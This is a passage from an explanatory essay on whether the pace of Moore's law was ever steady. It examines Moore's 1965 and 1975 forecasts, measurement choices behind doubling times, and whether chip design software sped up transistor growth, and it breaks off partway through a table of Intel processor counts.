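# Was Moore's law ever steady? Changes in the measured pace of computing improvement and their causes

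## What Moore's law measures, and what faster progress from better design tools would look like

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, put that interval at one year, and in 1975 he revised it to two. Popular accounts describe one constant pace that has held ever since, but Moore wrote in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that the name had spread to almost any trend in the chip industry that forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

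The measured pace has changed several times since 1959, by different amounts for transistor counts, speed and cost. One possible cause is feedback from better design tools. Engineers design chips with software, and better chips make the computers that run it faster, so each round of progress might speed up the next. Physics, money and coordination between firms could explain the same changes. Telling these causes apart requires being precise about what is growing.

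### The quantities that share the name

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon with a whole electronic circuit built on it. Its components are mostly transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, along with passive parts such as resistors and capacitors. Moore's 1965 forecast covered components of every kind, but nearly everyone since has counted only transistors, as Microprocessor Report (2004) pointed out. The choice makes a large difference for DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, which stores each bit with one transistor and one capacitor. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi's critical history from 2002, gives the example of a 16-kilobit DRAM chip from the mid-1970s, which had a little over 16,000 transistors but about 33,000 components. Switching from one count to the other therefore adds or removes a full doubling.

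Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit area of silicon. It rises when manufacturers move to a new manufacturing process, called a chip generation or technology node. By the classic rule, each new node shrinks the smallest feature by 30%. A transistor 0.7 times as long and 0.7 times as wide takes up 0.49 of the old area, so density roughly doubles. Nodes still have names that look like lengths, but the names stopped matching the chips' dimensions long ago. On the "5 nanometre" chips described in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, neighbouring transistor gates are 48 nanometres apart.

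The number of components per chip can grow faster than their density because chips can also get bigger. If density doubles every three years and the area of a chip grows by 12% a year, the count per chip doubles every two years. A widely quoted 1992 book by R. X. Cringely defined the law by transistors per square inch rather than per chip, and Tuomi found that a World Bank report and a prominent economist also substituted density for the count per chip.

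Processor speed is harder to measure than transistor count. Clock frequency determines how many cycles a processor runs each second, but not how much work it does in each cycle. Intel's 8088, an early personal computer processor, needed about 12 cycles for an average instruction; by 2002 processors could execute three or more instructions in a single cycle. Engineers therefore time processors on standard programs. The best-known set is the SPEC benchmark, which a group of workstation makers first issued in 1989 and has revised several times. One reason for the 1992 revision was that manufacturers had learned to write compilers, the software that turns a program into machine instructions, to suit the test programs. A SPEC score can therefore rise without any change to the chip. Combining scores from different editions into one series also requires an assumption about how they relate.

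Moore cared most about cost per transistor. In 2006 he divided the industry's yearly revenue by the number of transistors it shipped and got an average price of about 100 billionths of a dollar. Finished silicon had sold for roughly a billion dollars an acre for as long as Moore had been in the business, so the price per transistor fell as chipmakers fit more of them into the same area. Doubling the number of transistors per acre halved the price of each.

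The price of computing is what a buyer pays for a fixed amount of capability, so unlike the price of a transistor, it has to be adjusted for changes in quality. In the data Tuomi collected, the median desktop computer in the United States roughly doubled in price between 1976 and 1990 and was back near its 1978 price by 1999, but these prices don't account for how much the machines had improved. Economists calculate a quality-adjusted price either by following the price of an unchanged model from one year to the next, or by estimating statistically what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or speed, and subtracting the value of the added features. The two methods can give very different results. In a 1986 study of computer processors by Cole and colleagues, which Tuomi cites, prices fell 19.2% a year for 1972–1984 by the feature-based method and 8.5% by the unchanged-model method.

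Computation per unit of energy has improved at yet another rate. At an anniversary event covered by Fortune (2015), Intel's chief executive said that the company's chips had improved 3,500-fold in performance and 90,000-fold in energy efficiency since their introduction. These are round numbers for an audience, but counting from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, they imply that performance doubled about every 3.7 years and efficiency about every 2.7.

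### Doubling times, and where "18 months" came from

A growth rate and a doubling time carry the same information. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*t* after *t* years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
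| 25% | 3.1 years | 9-fold |
| 41% | 2.0 years | 31-fold |
| 52% | 1.7 years (20 months) | 66-fold |
| 59% | 1.5 years (18 months) | about 100-fold |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024-fold |

Over a few decades, different doubling periods lead to vastly different transistor counts. Microprocessor Report projected three versions of the law forward to 2004 from a chip with 50 components in 1965. Doubling every 24 months gave 37 million transistors, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 12 months 27.4 trillion. Intel's Pentium M had 170 million at the time, and the company's largest server processor had 592 million.

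The formula changes slightly for a falling price. If the price drops by a fraction *d* each year, it halves in ln 2 / −ln(1 − *d*) years. A drop of 20% a year means that the same money buys 25% more each year, so the halving time is 3.1 years. Tuomi found that studies available around 1990 put the fall in computer prices at 20 to 30% a year, but he mistakenly converted this to halving times of 45 and 32 months, which is what the formula for growth gives. The correct figures are 37 and 23 months. His conclusion still holds, since neither figure is 18 months.

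Most people know Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, but in a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore said, "I never said 18 months." He credited the figure to Dave House, an Intel executive. According to a recollection quoted in The Chip Letter, House reasoned that the number of transistors was doubling every two years while the transistors themselves were getting faster, so computer performance would double every 18 months. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* dates this to about 1975. Microprocessor Report gives a less flattering explanation, that people who wanted the law to fit the data split the difference between 12 and 24 months. Moore's account is more specific, but it rests on memory, and in 2005 he told Engineer Live only that the rule "probably came from Dave House". Either way, people soon applied the 18-month figure to transistor counts instead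 of performance. In April 2002, Intel wrote on its own website that Moore had predicted a doubling of transistors every 18 months.

Tuomi doubts that House's calculation could have produced the 18-month figure, because the figure was already in common use in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. But even slow growth was enough. Doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year and doubling every 18 months is 59%, so the transistors needed to speed up by only 12% a year to close the gap (1.41 × 1.12 ≈ 1.59). Tuomi's own data show desktop clock speeds growing about fourfold in the decade after 1976, or 15% a year. The flaw in House's calculation is the assumption that twice the transistors do twice the work. Intel's processors, rated in millions of instructions per second, improved about tenfold in their first ten years, a doubling time of three years.

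### How a change of pace looks on a chart, and how to make one by accident

On an ordinary chart, any exponential trend looks flat for a long time and then explosive. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplication, so a doubling from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 is as tall as one from 1 million to 2 million. Steady growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the pace changes once, for example from doubling every 24 months to every 18, the chart shows two straight lines that meet at a kink. If growth keeps accelerating, with the doubling time shrinking from 24 months to 20, then 16, and so on, the line curves upward throughout. A single improvement can also produce a step, which lifts the line to a higher level before growth continues at its old rate. If the data end soon after a step, analysts can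 easily mistake it for an acceleration.

All of this assumes that each chip is plotted at the right date, but a chip can be dated in more than one way. The 16-kilobit DRAM dates from 1976 if we use the year buyers could first get it. If we use the year it shipped in the largest volume, which presumably reflects when it was cheapest to make, Tuomi would date it to about 1983. On a trend that doubles every two years, a seven-year shift moves a point off the line by a factor of 11.

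A later memory chip, the 1-gigabit DRAM, shows how much the choice of dates can change the measured pace. The industry's roadmap recorded that the chip was demonstrated in 1997, reached customers as samples in 1999 and would enter volume production in 2003. It held 65,536 times as much as the 16-kilobit chip, which is 16 doublings. Memory doubled every 17 months if measured from 1976 to 1999, roughly first sale to first sale, but every 10 or 11 months if measured from 1983 to 1997, and every 20 months from 1976 to 2003. An analyst who dated old chips by volume and new ones by announcement would find an acceleration that never happened, and one who did the opposite would mistake steady growth for a slowdown.

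The choice of chips can distort the measured doubling time as much as the choice of dates. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Those two points give a doubling time of almost exactly two years, but they can't show whether the pace changed in between. When Tuomi plotted all of Intel's processors up to the Pentium III and Celeron, he got a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, about 33 months after the 80386 family arrived and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Some of that slowdown is probably an effect of counting every processor, because companies keep releasing variants of a processor for years, and each variant adds a later date without adding transistors.

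The Pentium 4 returned to the trend partly because Intel had begun to put cache, a small fast memory for data in use, on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Intel's 300 MHz Celeron of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors. A second version, released a couple of months later, had 19 million, and the extra ones were cache.

Price data have the same problem, because estimates for the late 1990s differ widely. In figures that Tuomi reports, Berndt and colleagues found that the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers fell by 18% a year in 1976–1989, 34% in 1989–1994 and 41% in 1994–1999. Pakes estimated that personal computer prices fell by about 17% a year in 1995–2000. Berndt and colleagues' figures suggest a clear acceleration, but if Pakes's estimate is used for the late 1990s, prices were falling no faster then than in the 1980s.

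### What design tools could do, and four tests

Design tools are the software engineers use to draw, simulate, synthesise and check a chip, while design ideas are new ways to organise the circuit or the processor. Only the tools improve more or less automatically as computers get faster, but an idea can transform the industry without any help from software. Moore (1979) wrote that in the 1960s complex chips tended to be unique, and manufacturers could not define ones that enough customers would use to justify the design work. Then a Japanese calculator company asked Intel to build 13 custom circuits, far more than its small engineering group could take on. Ted Hoff, an Intel engineer, proposed replacing them with a single general-purpose processor and a couple of memory chips. The processor became Intel's first microprocessor, and the plan eliminated most of the design work because far fewer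 chips had to be designed.

Better design tools can be necessary to sustain Moore's law without making it faster. The number of transistors on a new chip is limited by both what factories can make and what designers can finish. Suppose the factories' limit doubles every two years. If design tools improve at least that fast, transistor counts still double only every two years, because chips can't exceed what factories can make. If the tools don't improve, designers fall behind and transistor counts level off. Better tools can therefore prevent a slowdown, but a chart of transistor counts doesn't show slowdowns that were prevented. The tools produce faster growth only where design was the limit, and only until chips catch up with what factories can make, unless the software also speeds up work on manufacturing.

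In a conversation with the Caltech professor Carver Mead, transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005), Moore himself recalled that design effort had been growing exponentially. He said that systematic design methods ended that growth, and that without them "we wouldn't be able to design the products we make today at all". The transistor count of Intel's processors rose almost 19,000-fold from 1971 to 2000, so design teams would have had to grow as much if each transistor had kept taking the same amount of an engineer's time. Yet Moore also said that Intel never adopted the best-known of these methods, which Mead and Lynn Conway published in 1980. Intel kept its own approach, which took significantly more work but gave somewhat smaller chips, so for a while, at least, a rich company could use extra labour in place of a better method.

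The claim that tools sped up progress has to pass four tests (timing, place, effort and repetition), because engineers could have needed their tools even if the tools did not speed up progress.

If better design tools sped up progress, growth should rise after the tools spread. A rise that began earlier must have another cause. The rise should also lag behind the tools, because chips take years to reach the market. Intel, for example, announced its Itanium processor in 1994 and began selling it in 2001. When dates are as uncertain as those of the 16-kilobit DRAM, a match to within a year or two is weak evidence. Even a good match doesn't prove that the tools caused the rise, because firms, budgets and manufacturing methods change in the same years.

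Comparing processors with memory can help show whether faster progress came from better design tools or better manufacturing. A DRAM chip repeats one small cell millions of times, so it needs little design work per transistor, while a processor has many different parts. Both depend on much the same manufacturing technology. Better design tools should therefore help processors more, and if progress in both speeds up together, manufacturing is the likelier cause. The comparison has to exclude cache, the memory built into a processor, or use speed instead of transistor counts, because adding 11 million transistors of cache in one summer doesn't make a processor much harder to design.

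One sign of better design tools would be faster growth without a matching rise in staff and money. Moore told Scientific American in 1997 that work once done "relatively casually" now took teams of PhDs for an equivalent advance, and that Intel's research budget had gone from about $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion in a year. If growth speeds up while spending rises that much, the spending may be the whole explanation. Level growth with rising effort is harder to interpret, because the tools may have been useless, or they may have been very good while the problems got harder.

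Repetition is the most demanding of the four. A single rise in the growth rate could come from clearing one bottleneck, which can happen only once. If faster computers and better design tools improve each other in a feedback loop, the growth rate should rise again with each new generation of tools, and the line on the logarithmic chart should keep curving upward. A trend that bends once and then runs straight for fifteen years counts against a strong loop of this kind, even if design tools caused the bend.

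## Doubling every year, 1959–1975, and Moore's 1975 revision to two years

From 1959 to 1975, the number of components on the most complex chips roughly doubled every year. Growth then slowed to a doubling about every two years, the first recorded change of pace. Moore made his 1965 forecast while running research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, and his 1975 revision while at Intel. For the revision, he also identified the sources of the earlier growth.

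### Why the cheapest chip kept getting more complex

In 1965 integrated circuits were so expensive that few customers outside the military and the space programme bought them. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that they would become the cheapest way to buy electronics. His argument depends on how the cost per component changes with the number of components on a chip.

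Manufacturers print many copies of a chip on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cut the wafer up and package the copies that work. For simple chips, the silicon and the package cost about the same however many components are inside, so doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a speck of dust, which can ruin the chip, so the yield, or share of chips that work, falls as circuits grow. Past a certain size, the ruined chips cost more than the extra components save. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make.

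The cost per component rises very steeply as chips grow beyond the cheapest size. *Notes on Moore's Law* (Hoff, 2016) gives the example of a wafer with room for 200 chips, of which 10% work, yielding 20 good ones. If the chips have twice the area, fewer than 100 fit on the wafer. Each works only if both halves work, so the yield drops to about 10% of 10%, or 1%. The wafer produces about one good chip, which costs about 20 times as much as a small one but has only twice as many components, so each component costs about ten times as much.

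Many customers thought low yields would rule out complex chips. Moore later recalled that only 10 to 20% of individual transistors worked at the time, and critics reasoned that a circuit with eight transistors would work only 0.2^8 of the time, or about three times in a million. Chris Mack, a specialist in chip printing, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* (2015) that this calculation wrongly treated transistor failures as independent. A flaw is about as likely to ruin two neighbouring transistors as one, and the share of eight-transistor chips that worked was similar to the share of individual transistors that did. Yield depends mainly on the area of the circuit and the number of flaws in it.

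Manufacturers could therefore raise the most economical number of components per chip by removing flaws, which made larger chips practical, or by fitting more components into the same area. Early factories pressed the printing mask against the wafer, and the mask picked up particles that spoiled the next wafers. According to Hoff, later factories filtered the air, dressed workers in lint-free clothing and projected the pattern onto the wafer instead.

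In 1965 Moore thought that better yields needed "only the engineering effort", with no new research. He calculated that 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch at the precision manufacturers had already achieved. Engineers instead reached tens of thousands of components by making them smaller and packing them more tightly. As a result, Moore expected in 1975 that the largest chips would cover only 0.09 square inches by 1980, about a third of the area he had allowed in 1965.

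### Five data points

Moore's 1965 chart plotted five Fairchild devices without naming them. David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum, identified them decades later from a 1967 photograph and a handwritten memo. The photograph also includes two later chips. The table compares the component counts in EEJournal's *Moore’s Law and the Seven Devices* with an exact doubling every year from 1959.

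| Year | Device | Components | Exact yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half of a shift-register stage | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop, which stores one bit | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decimal counter | 58 | 64 |
| 1966 | Four-bit shift register | 125 | 128 |
| 1967 | Gate array | 264 | 256 |

The fit is very close, but the data are limited. The first device isn't an integrated circuit, and the 1965 one was still in Fairchild's laboratory when Moore plotted it. The chip in the photograph for 1963 has 33 components, and Laws inferred the 18-component chip from the height of Moore's point. Moore's own records can't settle the matter. *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015) reports that the notebook that would have covered 1963 to 1965 is missing from the museum's set.

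Moore extended the line by ten years, or ten more doublings, from about 60 components to about 65,000. He wrote that the rate could be expected to continue in the short term, "if not to increase". Hoff remembers Moore showing him the chart in 1968 and suggesting that Intel's planned products might speed up the growth. Moore told Scientific American in 1997 that the forecast's precision hadn't mattered, because he only wanted to persuade readers that complex chips would be cheap.

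Moore's 1975 update of the chart included no chips from between 1965 and 1968. Mollick (2006), in a history of how the law became established, points out that Moore plotted only chips close to the highest complexity possible at the time. Moore said in 1979 that he had struggled to find any such chips from those years. Mollick concludes that adding ordinary chips from the gap would make the chart look much less regular, although he could not find their exact component counts.

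The two later chips in the Fairchild photograph are almost exactly on the line, which complicates this account. Factories may have kept up with the trend while most useful products fell behind. The 1967 chip was a gate array, a grid of 32 ready-made logic gates that each customer could connect differently, so Fairchild could fill it with components without deciding what they were for. Its component count is only Laws's estimate from a photograph.

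### Where the sixteen doublings came from

Doubling every year from 1959 to 1975 gives 16 doublings, or about 65,000-fold growth. Moore (1975) split this growth into three parts in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, a speech to an engineering conference.

Chips had become larger. The most complex chip of 1975 had about 20 times the area of the 1959 transistor.

Circuit lines had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Density rises with the square of the reduction in line width and spacing. Moore fitted a trend to the average of the two and found that finer lines had raised density about 32-fold from 1959 to 1975.

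Larger chips and finer lines together account for 20 × 32 = 640-fold growth. That left a factor of about 100, which Moore attributed to "circuit and device" advances and later called cleverness. Since the factors multiply, their doublings add up:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Growth | Doublings | Doubling time on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 | 3.2 years |
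| Cleverness | about 100-fold | 6.7 | 2.4 years |
| All three | about 65,000-fold | 16.0 | 1.0 year |

The gains from cleverness came mostly from wasting less space on the chip. Early chips used much of their surface for wiring and for isolation structures, which keep neighbouring components from interfering with each other electrically. Looking back in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) credited new, more compact forms of isolation and metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) circuits, whose components engineers could pack more tightly. Designers also made more of the components as small as the manufacturing process allowed.

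Moore thought this source of growth was nearly exhausted. Without it, there would have been 9.3 doublings over the 16 years, or one every 20.6 months. He forecast one every two years because he had rounded. He explained in 1995 that the chart suggested larger chips and finer lines had supplied about 60% of the growth, but that he didn't trust the data to be that precise and called it half, which reduced the old rate of one doubling a year to one every two years.

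Later writers have disagreed about how much each factor contributed to the growth. Mollick attributes a little over two-thirds of it to larger chips and finer lines, while Tuomi attributes two-thirds to cleverness. By Moore's figures, larger chips and finer lines accounted for 9.3 of the 16 doublings, or 58%, and cleverness for the other 42%.

The Computer History Museum gives another reason for the revision. According to *1965*, a page in its online history of the chip, Moore lowered the rate after adding data that included more microprocessors, which are less dense than memory chips. Moore did not give this reason in his speech. He based the new rate entirely on the loss of cleverness, and the last chip on his chart was a memory chip.

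### The memory chip with no space left to save

That chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that stores each bit as a small packet of electric charge. To read the data, the chip passes the packets along a row. The storage area needs no electrical contacts inside it, so the electrodes that move the charge can be as close together as the manufacturing process allows. Moore estimated that better packing could improve on this design by less than a factor of four, and only in memories that deliver their bits one after another, so he used four as the limit on further gains from cleverness.

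Moore still expected yearly doubling to last until about 1980. Larger chips and finer lines were adding about 2.9 doublings every five years, so two more from cleverness would have brought the total to 4.9, or almost one a year. Moore later gave a simpler reason for expecting the slowdown so late. He "knew too much," he wrote in 2006, because Intel had a 64-kilobit CCD almost ready to announce and was working on a 256-kilobit one, and he assumed that these would keep the industry doubling every year.

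Neither chip reached the market. Around this time customers found that memory chips occasionally lost bits at random, and nobody could reproduce the errors. Engineers traced them to alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chips' packaging. A particle passing through the silicon released enough charge to wipe out stored bits. DRAM chips had the same problem, but CCDs were especially sensitive. Intel used its CCDs to study the problem and test solutions, and released no more CCD memories.

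Growth therefore slowed immediately instead of after five years. Tuomi records that Intel introduced its first 64-kilobit memory, a DRAM, in 1979. At one transistor and one capacitor per bit, it had about 131,000 components, four times as many as a 16-kilobit chip had in 1975. The count had doubled every two years, whereas yearly doubling would have brought it to more than 500,000.

Moore concluded in 1995 that he should have trusted his own calculation and drawn the slower line at once, starting from the roughly 32,000 components of the 1975 CCD. He expected the 64-megabit DRAM to go on sale that year or the next. It would have about 134 million components, or 12 doublings from the CCD, at a rate of one every 20 or 21 months. That is close to the 20.6 months he got by leaving out cleverness. Counting only the DRAM's transistors, as Moore did on his 1995 chart, gives 22 or 23 months.

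The two remaining sources of growth also behaved as Moore had expected. Through 1995, lines kept getting finer at almost exactly the earlier rate, and chip area grew only slightly more slowly than before. Neither trend changed sharply in 1975, as it would have if it had caused the slowdown. This is good evidence that the slowdown came from the third source.

Cleverness didn't disappear completely. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. He also gives the growth as 31% a year, which is a doubling every 31 months if it compounds yearly. Both rates are faster than finer lines can explain, since on Moore's trend they doubled density only every 38 months. DRAM designers probably still had some space to save because their chips were less tightly packed than a CCD. But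 even at Mollick's faster rate, factors other than finer lines doubled density only about every seven years, while cleverness had doubled it every 2.4 years before 1975.

### Did the yearly doubling really happen?

Tuomi objects to Moore's 1975 evidence on several grounds. The CCD stored 16,384 bits, and Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components, but he did his calculations as if it had about 64,000, the number that yearly doubling predicted. The factor of 100 for cleverness was the amount he needed to get from 640 to 64,000.

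Tuomi is right about the arithmetic, but correcting it changes little. Growth from 1 component to about 32,000 is 15 doublings in 16 years, or one every 12.8 months instead of every 12. Larger chips and finer lines still account for 640-fold growth, so the contribution from cleverness falls from about 100-fold to 51-fold, or 5.7 doublings. It is still the largest of the three, though only slightly larger than that of finer lines. The forecast doubling time after 1975 remains 20.6 months, because Moore calculated it from chip area and line width alone.

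Tuomi also objects that the CCD wasn't a typical product. Intel sold it under two names for a few months and then stopped making it. But the count doesn't depend on this chip. A 16-kilobit DRAM has about 33,000 components, and it was available by 1976 at the latest. Using it in place of the CCD gives 15 doublings in 17 years, or one every 13.6 months.

His most serious objection is that Moore changed what he was measuring. In 1965 Moore wrote about the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, but by 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips available. Moore defended this in the 1995 retrospective by arguing that costs rise so steeply beyond the cheapest point that the most complex chip can't be far past it. That is reasonable for the simple logic chips of the early 1960s. It is less convincing for a memory that Intel withdrew within months, at a time when the company's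 8080 processor had 4,500 transistors.

The pace for the chips that were cheapest per component is much less certain. If the 16-kilobit DRAM became the cheapest as soon as it went on sale in 1976, the cheapest size grew from 50 components to 33,000 in 11 years, doubling every 14 months. If it became the cheapest only when shipments peaked in 1983, the doubling time was 23 months. The true date probably lies between the two, since new chips start out expensive and a chip can be the cheapest for years before its sales peak. There is good evidence that the number of components on the most complex chips doubled about once a year, but Moore's original claim about the cheapest chips remains unproven.

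Moore's calculation also has a weakness that Tuomi doesn't mention. Moore counted components from the 1959 transistor but left that transistor out when he fitted the trend in line width, because its designers hadn't tried to use fine lines. The transistor's narrowest metal line was about 75 micrometres wide, with gaps of about 125. Going from those dimensions to the 5-micrometre lines of 1975 raised density about 400-fold, not 32-fold, which would leave only a factor of four for cleverness.

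Starting from the seven-component chip of 1962 avoids this problem. The component count grew about 4,700-fold from then to 1975, or 12.2 doublings. Moore's trends for chip area and line width account for 7.6 of those doublings, leaving 4.6, or about a 25-fold increase, for cleverness. The exact contribution of cleverness is therefore uncertain, but it was large, and losing it is enough to explain most of the slowdown.

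### Whether design tools had a part in it

Mollick attributes part of the cleverness to computer-aided design and part to the arrival of memory chips, which were easy to design. If design software produced much of this growth, it would deserve some credit for the yearly doubling. In his own explanations in 1975, 1995 and 2006, Moore mentioned design ideas and changes in how manufacturers built the components (isolation, MOS circuits and tighter packing), but not software.

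In 1965, Moore suggested that "design automation procedures" might turn a logic diagram into a chip without special engineering work. He hoped they would limit the cost of designing large circuits, and didn't suggest that they would make the component count grow faster. With its 1967 gate array, Fairchild supplied early tools of this kind, including programs that simulated the logic, placed the gates and routed the wires between them.

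The timing doesn't suggest that such tools sped up growth. From 1959 to 1967, the component count doubled every 12 months. Between the gate array, with 264 components, and the 1975 CCD, with about 32,000, it doubled every 14 months. The counts are too uncertain for this small difference to prove a slowdown, but they show no sign of the faster growth that better tools should have caused. The tools also kept improving after 1975, just as the growth from cleverness dwindled.

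The chips with the most components in the mid-1970s were memories, which need little design work per component. A shortage of design tools or engineers could hold back processors, and Moore warned in 1979 that design costs were rising fast, but such a shortage can't easily explain why progress in memories slowed. Moore gave no figures for staff or spending in either his 1965 article or his 1975 speech, so they can't be used to compare effort.

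The growth rate held roughly steady for 16 years and then fell, even though a feedback loop between computers and design tools should have made it rise repeatedly. Part of the early growth came from filling empty space on chips, which engineers could do only once. They happened to fill it at a fairly even pace, so the temporary gain looked like part of a permanent trend on a logarithmic chart.

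## The chip design bottleneck of the late 1970s and the software that relieved it

By the end of the 1970s, manufacturers could put more transistors on a chip than designers knew how to use. Over the next fifteen years, engineers automated much of the design work with software. If better design tools ever sped up Moore's law, they should have done so in this period, because the industry built them to relieve a known bottleneck. But the number of transistors on Intel's processors grew more slowly in the decade after automatic layout arrived than it had before.

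### Design costs overtake manufacturing costs

Moore had blamed the slowdown of 1975 on the lack of empty space left on memory chips. But in *Are We Really Ready for VLSI2?* (1979), a talk at Caltech, he argued that factories no longer limited what the industry could make, except in memory. (VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, meant chips with roughly 100,000 components or more.) Factories could already build devices two or three times as complex as the microprocessors of the day, but nobody had worked out what such devices should do.

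He measured design effort in person-months, from defining the product to laying out every shape on the chip. The effort needed to design a new chip had doubled every 2⅔ years. Because a person-month also cost about 10% more each year, the cost of a design doubled every two years. The number of components doubled just as fast, so the design cost per component stayed constant. Manufacturing a chip cost about the same however many components it had, so design was becoming the larger expense. A company pays for a design only once, but it needs enormous sales to spread out a cost that keeps doubling.

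The industry had faced the same problem between 1965 and 1968, when complex chips tended to be unique and also needed more connecting wires than their packages could hold. Moore remembered discussing how to design several hundred new chips every week and make only 10 to 100 copies of each. Design software that could have handled this work was "slow in coming", but calculators and memory chips let chipmakers sell many copies of a few designs. A calculator needed only about four chips and sold in huge numbers, and every computer could use the same memory chips. Moore said that the industry had "simply circumvented" the problem, and in 1979 he saw it returning.

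Lattin (1979), another Intel speaker at the conference, wrote in *VLSI Design Methodology* that one person could draw, check and correct five to ten transistors a day, even with a computer drawing system. He expected a 1982 processor to have well over 100,000 transistors, which would take 60 person-years to lay out and another 60 to debug.

Lattin wanted to build processors from repeated structures, as memory chips already were. He divided the number of transistors on each chip by the number that someone had to draw, and got about 1.1 for Intel's 8080 processor and 4.4 for its later 8086. The 8086 had six times as many transistors, but its designers drew only 6,600 of them, compared with 4,300 for the 8080. Lattin thought a ratio between 10 and 20 was possible and would cut the layout work for the 1982 chip from 60 person-years to 5.

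Intel's 80286 arrived on time in 1982 with 134,000 transistors. Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016) recount in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* that its engineers still translated most of the logic into circuits by hand. Design had become expensive, but this had not yet stopped transistor counts from growing.

### What each tool replaced

Design software already existed in 1979. IBM had used it since the late 1950s, and by 1966 its engineers could draw a circuit on a screen and have a computer turn it into mask patterns, according to the Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs*. Over the following decades, software took over one stage of chip design after another. Gelsinger and his co-authors describe how this happened at Intel. They are well informed but hardly neutral, because they built or managed many of these tools.

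In the 1970s Intel's engineers did most of their circuit design with pencil and paper. They could test small circuits with a version of SPICE, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, that calculates how the voltages in a circuit change over time. SPICE reduced the need for hand calculation and trial circuits, but Intel's version could handle only a few hundred transistors at once, while the 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000.

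The next advance was more a design idea than a program. In a 1980 textbook, Carver Mead and Lynn Conway replaced each factory's long list of permitted widths and gaps with simple multiples of one basic length. A designer could then draw a chip without knowing the details of the factory that would make it. Mead (1979) had called for "a clean, standard interface" between many small design groups and a few manufacturers. Conway taught the approach at MIT in 1978. *The MPC Adventures* (1981) describes how universities then had students' designs made together on shared chips.

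Moore later recalled that Intel never adopted the Mead–Conway method. That seems true of its layouts, but Gelsinger and colleagues credit Mead and Conway's book with inspiring how Intel simulated its processors. In this approach, every signal must settle before the next tick of the chip's clock, so engineers can check the logic separately from its timing. This makes the simulation far simpler.

Hardware description languages, which describe in text how data move between a chip's storage registers in each clock cycle, grew out of programs that simulated circuits. For a mathematics chip in 1978, Intel engineers wrote a FORTRAN program that imitated circuits they had already drawn. For the 80286, they wrote the program first and then drew circuits to match it. They had to compare the two signal by signal, and every change to one meant changing the other.

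Automatic placement and routing replaced much of the drawing on the next processor, the 386, which Intel introduced in 1985. The company had switched to a type of circuit called CMOS, which worked well with a library of ready-made logic gates, groups of transistors that each perform one basic logical operation. A Berkeley program called TimberWolf arranged the gates by simulated annealing. It starts with a poor arrangement, tries random changes and keeps those that shorten the wiring. Early on it also accepts some changes that lengthen the wiring, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre layout. This takes a great deal of computing, so Intel ran TimberWolf on an IBM mainframe. Another program then connected the gates.

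Logic synthesis automated the remaining manual translation, by taking a description of what a circuit should do and finding a compact set of gates that does it. For the 486, begun in 1986 and released in 1989, Intel combined its own description language, a synthesis program written by Berkeley students and automatic layout. Together, these could turn text into finished circuitry without anyone drawing it. Intel used them only for control logic, which is irregular and tedious to design, and engineers still laid out the parts that do arithmetic by hand.

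The labour savings at Intel are hard to measure. About 100 people designed the 486, and the company believed that older methods would have required a much larger team, but nobody tried them for comparison. The clearest figure comes from the Pentium, released in 1993, where layout had again become the slowest step. The layout designers had been using a new drawing editor in the same way as the old one, and some training and a few programs to help with it tripled their output within weeks.

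### Did transistor counts grow faster afterwards?

If the tools sped up growth, transistor counts should have doubled faster from the mid-1980s. Tuomi's fits to Intel's processors, described earlier, suggest that they doubled more slowly, with the doubling time rising from about 22 months to 33 and then 54. But the count doubled every 24.5 months on average between 1971 and 2000, so at some point before 2000 it must have grown much faster than his later fits imply.

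Part of the explanation is that Tuomi counted every version of every processor, including 18 of the Pentium II. If we count only the first chip in each family, the number of transistors rose from 3.1 million for the Pentium in 1993 to 7.5 million for the Pentium II in 1997, a doubling every 38 months. Growth was slow in those years, but not nearly as slow as the 54-month figure suggests.

Cache also distorts the figures. The Pentium Pro and Pentium II kept their larger cache on separate chips inside the same package, so the processor's transistor count left it out. Intel began moving this cache onto the processor with the second Celeron in 1998. As a result, growth looks too slow before that year and too fast afterwards.

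The table includes only the first processor in each family and divides the record at the 80286, the last one before automatic layout. The transistor counts up to 1993 come from Gelsinger and colleagues, who give 2,300 for the earliest processor instead of 2,250.

| Processors | Transistors | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4004 (1971) to 80286 (1982) | 2,300 to 134,000 | 22–23 months |
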